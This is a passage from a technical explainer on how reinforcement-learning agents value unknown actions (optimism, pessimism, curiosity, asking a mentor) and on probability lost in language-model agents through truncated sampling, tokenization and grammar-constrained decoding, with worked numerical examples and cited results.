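The proof that this is efficient compares the agent's model with reality. The best policy's value is at least as high in the model as in reality, because the model's rewards are at least as high as the real ones. The model is also accurate, apart from sampling error, on any path that stays within known pairs. It can therefore overestimate the agent's average reward only through paths that reach an unknown pair, and by at most Rmax times the probability of such a path. If the agent's average reward is α below the optimum, it must have at least an α/Rmax chance of trying an unknown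 pair within the next T steps. With Rmax = 1, for example, a shortfall of 0.1 means at least a 10 percent chance. There are finitely many pairs and each needs finitely many records to become known, so the agent can't keep falling short by that much indefinitely.

With high probability, R-max comes within a chosen error ε of the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states N, the number of actions, T and the required precision. That number can still be very large. The proof requires more than (4NTRmax/ε)³ records per pair, which is 64 billion for ten states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1.

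None of this protects an agent from a mistake it can't undo. At the cliff described earlier, jumping is an untried action, so an R-max agent values it at Rmax and jumps, unless the safe action already gives that much reward. The guarantee still holds after the fall because Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state. They justify this with an example where one wrong action at the start leads to a state of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge can't know which action to avoid, so it can learn only about states it can visit many times. They consider their results interesting mainly where every state can be reached from every other.

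*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Trying an untried action could trap the agent in low reward, but avoiding it could mean missing the high reward, so no exploration rule can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

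### Rewarding information

R-max gives the same bonus to everything it hasn't learned. A knowledge-seeking agent instead values an action by how much it expects to find out. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* covers two kinds. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose percepts it can't predict, so noise easily distracts it. A fair coin, for example, supplies one unpredictable bit per flip, however many times it is flipped. An information-seeking agent prefers actions it expects to change its beliefs about which environment it is in, so it isn't distracted by coin flips, which don't change those beliefs.

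Missing probability can mislead the first kind of agent badly. In the paper's example, an agent gives equal weight to two environments. Action α returns a 0 in one and a 1 in the other, but in both there is only a 0.1 chance that any percept comes back. Action β returns a 0 in both, with a 0.5 chance. Only α can tell the environments apart. Without normalization, the agent adds up −p log₂ p over the possible percepts:

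- For α, each percept has probability 0.05, which gives 2 × 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.432.
- For β, the only percept has probability 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The agent takes β and learns nothing. All of β's score comes from the missing half, which the agent wrongly treats as something to learn. Stepwise normalization gives α a score of 1 bit and β a score of 0, so the agent takes α. The paper therefore defines both kinds of agent with the normalized mixture.

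This repair is incomplete for the information-seeking agent because the agent's formula normalizes only the mixture. The formula averages log₂(ν/ξ_norm), where ν is one environment's probability for a percept and ξ_norm is the mixture's normalized probability. In the example above, α then scores −0.23 and β −0.5. This correctly ranks α above β, but a third, uninformative action that was certain to return a 0 in both environments would score 0 and beat α. If neither probability were normalized, α would score 0.1, which is a one-in-ten chance of learning one bit, and the other two actions would score 0.

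Normalizing everything would give α a full bit, as if the percept were sure to arrive. That is reasonable if the missing probability is a defect of the model. But if it reflects a real 90 percent chance of death, the agent would still choose α over a safe action that offered 0.9 bits.

Curiosity is also dangerous when no probability is missing. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents whose policy becomes as good as the best one still available, in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an untested course of action might always yield more reward. If the true environment never offers permanent near-maximal reward, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognizable opportunity with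 even a small fixed chance of causing it. These events include the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer do anything that might destroy it has lost so many abilities that Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated.

The results cover all known agents of this type, including BayesExp, which seeks information when there is enough to gain and reward otherwise. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal under this definition, because no other policy would do better from there.

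### Valuing the unknown at the lowest reward

Pessimism suits offline learning, in which an agent learns from fixed, recorded data and can't try anything out. An optimistic model would be useless there because the agent would plan around imagined rewards it could never check.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of construction as R-max, but with a penalty for unknown pairs instead of a reward. In the ideal version, a pair counts as known only if the learned model's predictions are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the true probabilities, so a pair may count as unknown even if the model happens to be right about it. Nobody can check this guarantee in practice, so the researchers trained four neural networks on the same data, with different starting weights and data orders. If any two networks disagree about the next state by more than a threshold, the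 pair counts as unknown.

Every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which gives a reward of −κ at every step. If κ equals the largest possible reward, HALT has the lowest value any future can have, which matches the worst-case rule of the third view. Known pairs keep their ordinary rewards and predictions, and the agent can plan in this model with any standard method.

The resulting guarantee has two sides. A policy's value in the pessimistic model can't exceed its real value by more than the model's errors on known pairs and starting states account for. The agent also loses something by refusing to enter the unknown. Apart from errors in the model and the planning, its shortfall from the best policy is at most

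(2Rmax / (1 − γ)) × E[γ^T]

where T is the step at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy stays in known territory for 500 steps, the bound is about 1.3. If it leaves after 100 steps, the bound is about 73, so the guarantee says little. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better.

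The model-error term of the bound is looser. It equals 2γRmaxα/(1 − γ)², so at γ = 0.99 the bound allows an error of 0.001 in the known region to shift the value by about 20Rmax. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method works than the theorem is.

The experiments used simulated walking and hopping robots. MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, while the next best algorithm led on 5. On D4RL, a standard benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets, and the next best method, CQL, averaged 54.9. Planning in the learned model without HALT often worked about as well as earlier algorithms at first, but performance could collapse after a few hundred policy updates as the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

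Pessimism doesn't make up for poor data. The learned policy for a four-legged robot scored about 1,000 with data collected by an untrained random policy, compared with about 3,700 with data collected by a partly trained one.

### Recent offline methods

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind, but many newer methods replace the hard boundary with a gradual penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

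adjusted reward = r − λu

where u measures the model's uncertainty from lack of data, usually as disagreement among several networks, and λ sets how much the agent minds. With λ = 2, a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 count as 0.4. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the tradeoff in a test with a simulated walking robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. A larger λ lowered both, and it narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated performance.

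Other designers keep an absorbing state but change its reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout at an unknown state-action pair and assigns zero value to everything afterwards. As with death under the first view, this is pessimistic only if the agent can normally expect a return above zero.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) criticizes penalties for depending on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, and instead builds uncertainty about the transitions into the objective that the agent maximizes. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) likewise optimizes the policy against unfavorable transitions. It reports that its method has the best average score on D4RL among the methods compared, and that it beats PMDB, a related method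 that plans for a bad percentile of the possible transitions, in 11 of 18 environments.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) breaks most sharply with pessimism by valuing the unknown at its average over plausible models. Its simplest test has two arms, and the data cover only the first, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always pulls the first arm, while an agent that averages over models tries the second after deployment and then commits to the better one. If the averaging agent uses ten of a hundred pulls for this test, it loses 3 units of reward compared with always pulling the first arm when the second arm's mean reward is 0.2, and gains 30 when it is 0.8.

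For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues train 100 networks and draw one for each rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn which network best matches the world it is in. The rollout stops when disagreement among the networks exceeds the highest level found in the data, and the agent then uses a value estimate in place of the remaining rewards. These estimates tend to be too high, so it helps to make them later, when discounting shrinks them more. At γ = 0.99, an estimate is multiplied by 0.95 after 5 steps but by only 0.08 after 256. When they instead stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

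| Benchmark | Averaging agent | Best competing model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robotic hand) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The averaging agent achieved the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. It did well where the data came from poor policies or covered a moderate range of behavior. Where the data came from decent policies but covered little other behavior, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. Adding a penalty could help a great deal on these narrow datasets, and on one hopper dataset it raised the score from 54 to 106.

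So pessimism helps when the data already show a good way to behave, and averaging helps when they don't. These results come from simulations, however, where a fall only reduces the reward. The researchers also tuned their settings by performance in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a designer who has only the recorded data.

### Asking for help

The delivery robot might also be able to ask someone who knows the area. Suppose the unknown is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. If the robot asks first, it earns 4 or 10, for an average of 7, while its best plan without asking is worth 5.5. An averaging robot would give up as much as 1.5 for the answer. A pessimistic robot would give up nothing, because its worst case is 4 whether it asks or not. An optimistic robot would also give up nothing, because it already expects 10. This is a reason to build asking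 into an agent as a rule, instead of having it ask only when it values the answer.

The paper by Cohen and colleagues on curiosity proposes an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more information the agent expects to gain from exploration, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

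Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, connect asking directly to missing probability. Their agent tries to act as a demonstrator would. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

P(agent takes a) = min over plausible models π of π(a)

P(agent asks) = 1 − Σₐ P(agent takes a)

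If the agent asks, the demonstrator chooses the action, and the agent learns from the choice. Suppose there are three models:

| Model | Weight | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With A and B as the plausible models, the agent goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.2, stops with 0.1 and asks with the remaining 0.2. Normalizing the first three probabilities would scale their sum from 0.8 to 1 and hide the disagreement between A and B.

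A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. At α = 0.1, C would need a weight of 0.1 and doesn't qualify. At α = 0.01 it qualifies, which lowers the probabilities of left and right to zero, so the agent asks 90 percent of the time. A smaller α makes the agent safer, but it also makes the agent ask more often.

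The theorem on how often it asks concerns the probability θ_t of asking at step t:

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the weight that the agent initially gives the true model. The sum is finite, so the agent may go on asking forever but does so less and less often. The true model remains in the plausible set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be much smaller than w.

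The bound is extremely loose. In a toy example, the agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million possible models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the right-hand side of the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

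Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the agent in charge, although the bound on the agent's probability shrinks much more slowly than the demonstrator's probability. These results assume that the true demonstrator is among the agent's models, which they concede is often unrealistic. If every model is wrong in the same way, their predictions match, no probability is left over, and the agent doesn't ask.

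Plaut and colleagues detect unfamiliarity by distance instead of disagreement. Their agent works out which action it would take, then asks the mentor if it has no record of the mentor taking that action in a sufficiently similar state. The method assumes that an action the mentor considers right in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Under this and some standard assumptions, both the agent's average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and no state ever recurs exactly. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the cliff without jumping off it, provided that the mentor avoids it.

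The bound on the number of questions depends heavily on how many dimensions it takes to describe a state. With n dimensions and T steps, it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, this is about 32,000 questions in one dimension and more than 500,000 in ten.

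## Language-model agents: probability lost between tokens and actions

Cohen and colleagues' imitation agent asks for help with a probability equal to whatever its models leave unassigned. A language-model agent can also leave probability unassigned. Its next-token probabilities always add up to one, but the probabilities of the complete texts that its software can carry out can add up to less, as the opening section noted.

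The rest of the probability can go to texts that never end, to other ways of splitting the same text into tokens, or to outputs that aren't on the agent's list of actions. The last share is often the largest.

### Texts that never end

A model finishes a text by producing a special end token. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give a small example with two letters. At the start and after every "a", the model writes "a" with probability 0.7, writes "b" with probability 0.2 and ends with probability 0.1. After a "b", it writes "b" forever. The probabilities add up to one at every step, but a finite text can contain only the letter "a", so all finite texts together get

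0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 1/3.

The other two thirds goes to infinite texts. This reverses the situation in AIXI's model, where the missing probability belongs to histories that stop.

Du and colleagues call a model tight if finite texts get all the probability. A model can have a positive chance of ending at every step and still not be tight. In another of their examples, a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, has a 50 percent chance of ending at the first step, then 27 percent, 12 percent, 5 percent and so on, each given that the text hasn't ended yet. These chances shrink so fast that finite texts get only about 70 percent of the probability. If the chance of ending at step t shrinks as slowly as 1/(t + 1), the model is tight. In general, a model is tight exactly when the chances of ending at each step add up to infinity or one of them equals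 one.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, and Du and colleagues prove that every Transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Its internal outputs stay within a bounded region however long the text gets, so the end token's probability never falls below some positive constant c. The chance that the model is still writing after n tokens is therefore at most (1 − c)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

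The constant can be tiny, however. If the end token has a one-in-a-million chance at each step, the model has about a 90 percent chance of still generating text after 100,000 tokens. Tightness rules out infinite texts, but an answer can still reach a length limit, and the trainer then has to decide whether to mask it.

### How truncated sampling can remove the end token

The theorem covers the model's own probabilities, but most software changes them before choosing a token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common rules:

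- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p.
- Min-p sampling keeps tokens that are at least a given fraction as likely as the most likely one.
- Epsilon sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability.

*FlashSampling* (2026) reports that vLLM, a program for serving language models, applies top-k and then top-p. After any of these rules, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This is stepwise normalization, and it fills a gap that the designer created on purpose.

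Suppose a model gives "very" a probability of 0.70, "so" 0.25 and the end token 0.05 at every step. Its texts end after about twenty steps on average. Top-k sampling with k = 2 drops the end token and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.74 and 0.26, so the text never ends, even though the model gives infinite texts probability zero.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove that this can happen with any rule that drops even one token per step. They construct a network that always ranks the end token last but still gives it enough probability that its texts end. Their theorem also covers greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

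To see how often this happens in practice, Welleck and colleagues had trained models continue passages from Wikipedia. They counted a continuation as unending if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of any training sequence. When the models sampled from their full probabilities, every continuation ended. With greedy decoding, about 12 percent failed to end for a simple recurrent network and 1.5 percent for a more advanced one. Top-k and top-p sampling failed in at most 0.13 percent of cases. For GPT-2, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, 38 percent of greedy continuations reached a shorter limit of 500 tokens.

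These models are tiny by current standards, and a finite length limit can't be used to distinguish a very long text from an endless one. But the sampling rules were compared on the same models, so the difference in results comes from the rules.

The simplest fix is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Rescaling can then only raise its probability, so if the model's chance of ending has a positive lower bound, the sampler's does too. This doesn't fix greedy decoding, which picks the end token only when it is the most likely choice. For greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues built models in which the end token's probability rises at every step. All of GPT-2's continuations then ended within the limit, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

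### Training on truncated samples

Truncation causes another problem when a model learns from its own samples. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability when the sampler drew it. This ratio corrects for changes in the model since then.

Suppose a token has probability 0.45 and the tokens kept after truncation have a total probability of 0.9. The sampler draws the token with probability 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. If the trainer then computes the token's probability over the full vocabulary, it gets 0.45 and a ratio of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, as if the model had become less likely to choose the token, even though the model hasn't changed. The trainer also gives some probability to tokens that the sampler could never have drawn, which violates an assumption behind the correction.

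*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a remedy called Keep Sampling Mask. The sampler records which tokens it removed at each step, and the trainer removes the same tokens before it computes the current model's probability. Both probabilities in the example are then 0.5, so their ratio is 1.

DeepSeek's researchers still want truncation during training because it keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming targets for the model to learn. They report that top-p sampling with the saved mask preserves language consistency, but they observed this in their own training and give no measured comparison with other remedies.

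The mask also limits what the model can learn from the reward. After masking, a token's probability depends only on the scores of the remaining tokens, so the reward doesn't directly raise or lower the score of a removed one. If the end token falls below the cutoff at some step, a reward for that step can't directly make the model more likely to stop there.

### Several spellings of one text

Language models usually split text into tokens with a fixed procedure that gives each text one standard, or canonical, tokenization. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "the" into a single token, but the model can also write "t" followed by "he", which looks the same to a reader. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds of possible tokenizations for "Hello, world". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that this number generally grows exponentially with the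 length of the text.

Only canonical tokenizations occur in the training data, but the model still assigns some probability to noncanonical ones. Software usually computes a text's probability from its canonical tokenization alone. These probabilities add up to less than one over all texts.

The total, which Vieira and colleagues call the canonicality rate, is the chance that a text sampled from the model is canonical from beginning to end. Ruling out all other tokenizations and rescaling divides the probability of every canonical text by this rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the log-probability of held-out texts by about 1.4 bits per text. The canonicality rate is therefore about 2^−1.4, or 0.38, and about 62 percent of the probability goes to non-canonical tokenizations. The same calculation gives rates from about a quarter for the medium-sized GPT-2 to a little over half for Llama 3.2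 3B.

The loss is large because one unusual token anywhere makes the whole text non-canonical. In a text of 256 tokens, a loss of 0.4 percent per token lowers the rate of canonical texts to about 0.36.

In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) started from given texts instead of sampling freely. They found that the canonical tokenization has most of a text's probability, and that much of the rest belongs to tokenizations that only split one of its tokens in two. This is consistent with the low canonicality rates because they looked at quiz answers and translated sentences, while the canonicality rate covers everything a model might write, including long and strange texts.

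An agent that chooses among given texts therefore has little to gain from the other tokenizations. Pohl and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions by choosing the answer with the highest canonical probability, then the one with the highest estimated probability over all its other tokenizations. The other tokenizations carried information, but they rarely gave better results than the canonical one. Among the fifteen combinations of model and question set where both estimation methods' results count, they did so in only three, using the better method. Gemma 3 27B answered 93 percent of one set of science questions correctly with the canonical tokenization and 81 percent with the others.

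An agent also reads its own earlier output, which may contain unusual tokenizations. *Broken Tokens?* finds that models handle them well as input. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares a model's outputs for different tokenizations of the same text and finds that this robustness varies by language.

A designer can also prevent non-canonical output by masking any token that would produce it. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) shows that this masking brings the model's output closer to the distribution it learned from. Non-canonical output also matters commercially, because a service that charges by the token can charge different prices for the same text.

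### Scoring a list of actions

An agent can lose far more probability when it must choose from a list of actions. Suppose a game accepts only "go" and "pick up the key". "Go" is one token with probability 0.2. "Pick up the key" is four tokens with probability 0.6 each, so its probability is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. The remaining 0.67 belongs to outputs the game doesn't accept.

| Score | "Go" | "Pick up the key" |
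|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Total probability, rescaled | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Average per token | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average per token, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The average is a geometric mean, which for the longer action is the fourth root of 0.13. The model and the list are the same in every row, but the agent's preferred action changes.

The rescaled totals are the probabilities with which the agent would end up taking each action if the model wrote freely and the game rejected every unlisted output and prompted the model again. The agent would go 61 percent of the time, after about three attempts on average. If each rejected output used up a turn instead, the agent would waste two thirds of its turns. Designers use the per-token average to correct for length, because every additional token lowers an action's total probability, even if the action is sensible. That average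 doesn't correspond to the probability of any event.

Rescaling over the list can also hide the fact that the model gives every listed action a low probability. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.98 to asking which key the player means, but the list has no such action. If "go" has 0.012 and "pick up the key" has 0.008, rescaling turns them into 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent acts as if it had an ordinary preference between them. Cohen and colleagues' imitation agent would treat the missing 0.98 as a reason to ask.

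### What happens when agents train with each score

*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores in agents trained with reinforcement learning. Its system, TWOSOME, uses LLaMA-7B to score every valid action, normalizes the scores across those actions and samples one. PPO then adjusts a small set of added parameters according to the reward.

The researchers tested a per-word average as well as total probability and the per-token average. They had noticed that when a word consists of several tokens, the first is often uncertain and the rest are almost fully predictable. For example, if "chop" is split into "ch" with probability 0.1 and "op" with probability 0.95, the total is 0.095, but the per-token average is 0.31. The action's score triples only because the tokenizer splits the word. The per-word average stays at 0.095.

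The test tasks were making two salads in a simulated kitchen, heating a pancake, and settling down in front of a television with snacks. The success rates after training were:

| Task | No training | Total probability | Per-token average | Per-word average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heating a pancake | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
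| Snacks and television | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

In the training curves, agents using total probability learned quickly at first, but their performance then dropped suddenly in three of the four tasks. The researchers explain that total probability favors short actions, which speeds up learning when those actions are the right ones but makes training less stable. Training with the per-token average was more stable but slow in the kitchen tasks, and the per-word average worked best overall.

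This evidence is modest because each result is the mean of only three training runs. A rate of 0.67 with the reported spread means that one of the three runs failed completely, so the advantage of averaging in the final scores comes from two failed runs. Training can also correct a poor initial score, since the reward changes the model's probabilities. The choice of score matters most for exploration, because it determines which actions the agent tries before it has learned much.

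The method also requires a lot of computation, because the model must process every valid action before each choice. Tan and colleagues concede that training an ordinary PPO agent from scratch is far faster and takes far less computation. That agent solved three of the tasks every time but succeeded in only a third of its attempts at the television task.

### Answers that compete with their own paraphrases

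A sensible action can have a low total probability because it is long, or because the model splits probability among several ways of phrasing it. In the game, some of the missing 0.67 might belong to "grab the key". If that phrase has probability 0.1, the two ways of taking the key together have 0.23, more than the 0.2 for "go". Rescaling over the list still favors "go", because it divides the missing probability in proportion to the listed actions' own scores.

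*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified this problem in multiple-choice tests. If the correct answer is "computer", the model may give part of its probability to "PC", which means the same thing but isn't one of the choices. A wrong answer with fewer synonyms can then score higher.

Their correction divides each answer's probability by its typical probability in that kind of task. Suppose "go" has probability 0.2 now and 0.25 in a typical situation in the game, while "pick up the key" has 0.13 now and 0.02 typically. The ratios are 0.8 and 6.5, so the agent picks up the key. If paraphrases take the same share of an answer's probability in both cases, the division cancels their effect. But it also removes any preference for actions that are usually right, and an agent may need that preference.

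*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from unlisted outputs can't change the top answer if their total probability is less than the gap between the two leading answers. Even giving all of that probability to the runner-up wouldn't close the gap. With listed probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, for example, the remaining 0.05 is smaller than the gap of 0.15. In the game, the missing 0.67 is far larger than the gap of 0.07, so the ranking could change. As the title indicates, getting a model to put more probability on the listed answers doesn't always make it more accurate, because it can put all its probability on the list and still rank a wrong answer first.

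### Masking tokens is not the same as conditioning on a valid text

A list works only when there are few possible actions. An agent that writes code or calls tools has too many to score individually, so its software often uses grammar-constrained decoding. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. At each step, the software masks every token that can't lead to a valid text and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

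Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to beginning a text with A and 0.1 to beginning it with B. Only 1 percent of the probability after A leads to valid texts, but everything after B is valid. The mask allows both beginnings because each can still lead to a valid text, so the agent starts with A 90 percent of the time. It then has to choose a valid continuation, however low its probability under the model.

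If we condition on the whole text being valid, each beginning counts only to the extent that its continuations are valid:

- A has 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- B has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The probability of A is then 0.009/0.109, or about 0.08. This is the same difference as between stepwise and whole-future conditioning under the second view. *GrammarRL* (2026) attributes it to the mask, which checks whether a valid ending exists but not how probable the valid endings are.

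*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, in which a string that starts with 0 may continue only with zeros. The 17 valid strings are "00000" and the sixteen that start with 1. If the model assigns equal probability to all 32 strings, each valid one should have probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and the rest must then be 0, so "00000" gets probability 1/2. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the general problem as committing to a beginning even when its most probable continuations are errors, which amplifies texts to which the model assigns low probability.

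Masking does little harm when it removes little probability at each step, and it can even turn out better than conditioning. Vieira and colleagues compared the two as ways of enforcing canonical tokenization. Their scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in bits per text, show how badly each version predicts held-out text, so lower is better:

| Test texts | No constraint | Masking each token | Conditioning on the whole text |
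|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| WikiText | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

Conditioning raises the probability of every canonical text by the same factor, whatever the dataset. Masking helps most with texts where the model would otherwise give a lot of probability to non-canonical tokens along the way, and WikiText apparently has more of these. Vieira and colleagues still regard conditioning as correct in principle, because only it preserves the relative probabilities of all canonical texts.

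Preserving those probabilities is useful only if the grammar suits the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies mismatches among the code a model tends to write, the code a task requires and the code a constraint allows. When the constraint matched the task, it helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Ways to correct the mask

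The simplest exact method is to let the model write freely, discard invalid texts and try again. In the example with A and B, 10.9 percent of texts are valid, so this takes about nine attempts on average, but under a strict grammar it could take millions.

Vieira and colleagues also describe a method that keeps the mask but weights the finished texts. Each text's weight is the product of the total probabilities of the tokens the mask allowed at each step. Suppose that masking produces 90 texts that begin with A, each with a weight of 0.01, and 10 that begin with B, each with a weight of 1. A then gets 0.9 of the total weight of 10.9, or about 8 percent, as it should. But the agent has to write many texts to choose one.

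Grammar-aligned decoding, which *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* credits to Park and colleagues, learns from earlier samples. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much of the probability after each beginning leads to invalid texts. If its first attempt revealed all the invalid continuations of A, it would lower A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009 for the next attempt. Its probabilities approach the correct ones as it draws more samples. This helps when software samples repeatedly from the same prompt, but less when an agent acts once and moves on to a new situation.

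Later methods have the same goal. *AdapTrack* (2025) requires that a valid program twice as likely as another under the model stay twice as likely under constrained decoding. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a lightweight correction that also leaves the language model unchanged.

*GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask in place, using a reward for each complete text and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. As with DeepSeek's saved mask, the model learns under the same restrictions that applied when it wrote the text. Training makes A rarer if the few valid texts that begin with it earn low rewards, but A can stay common if they earn high rewards, even though conditioning would cut its probability to 8 percent.
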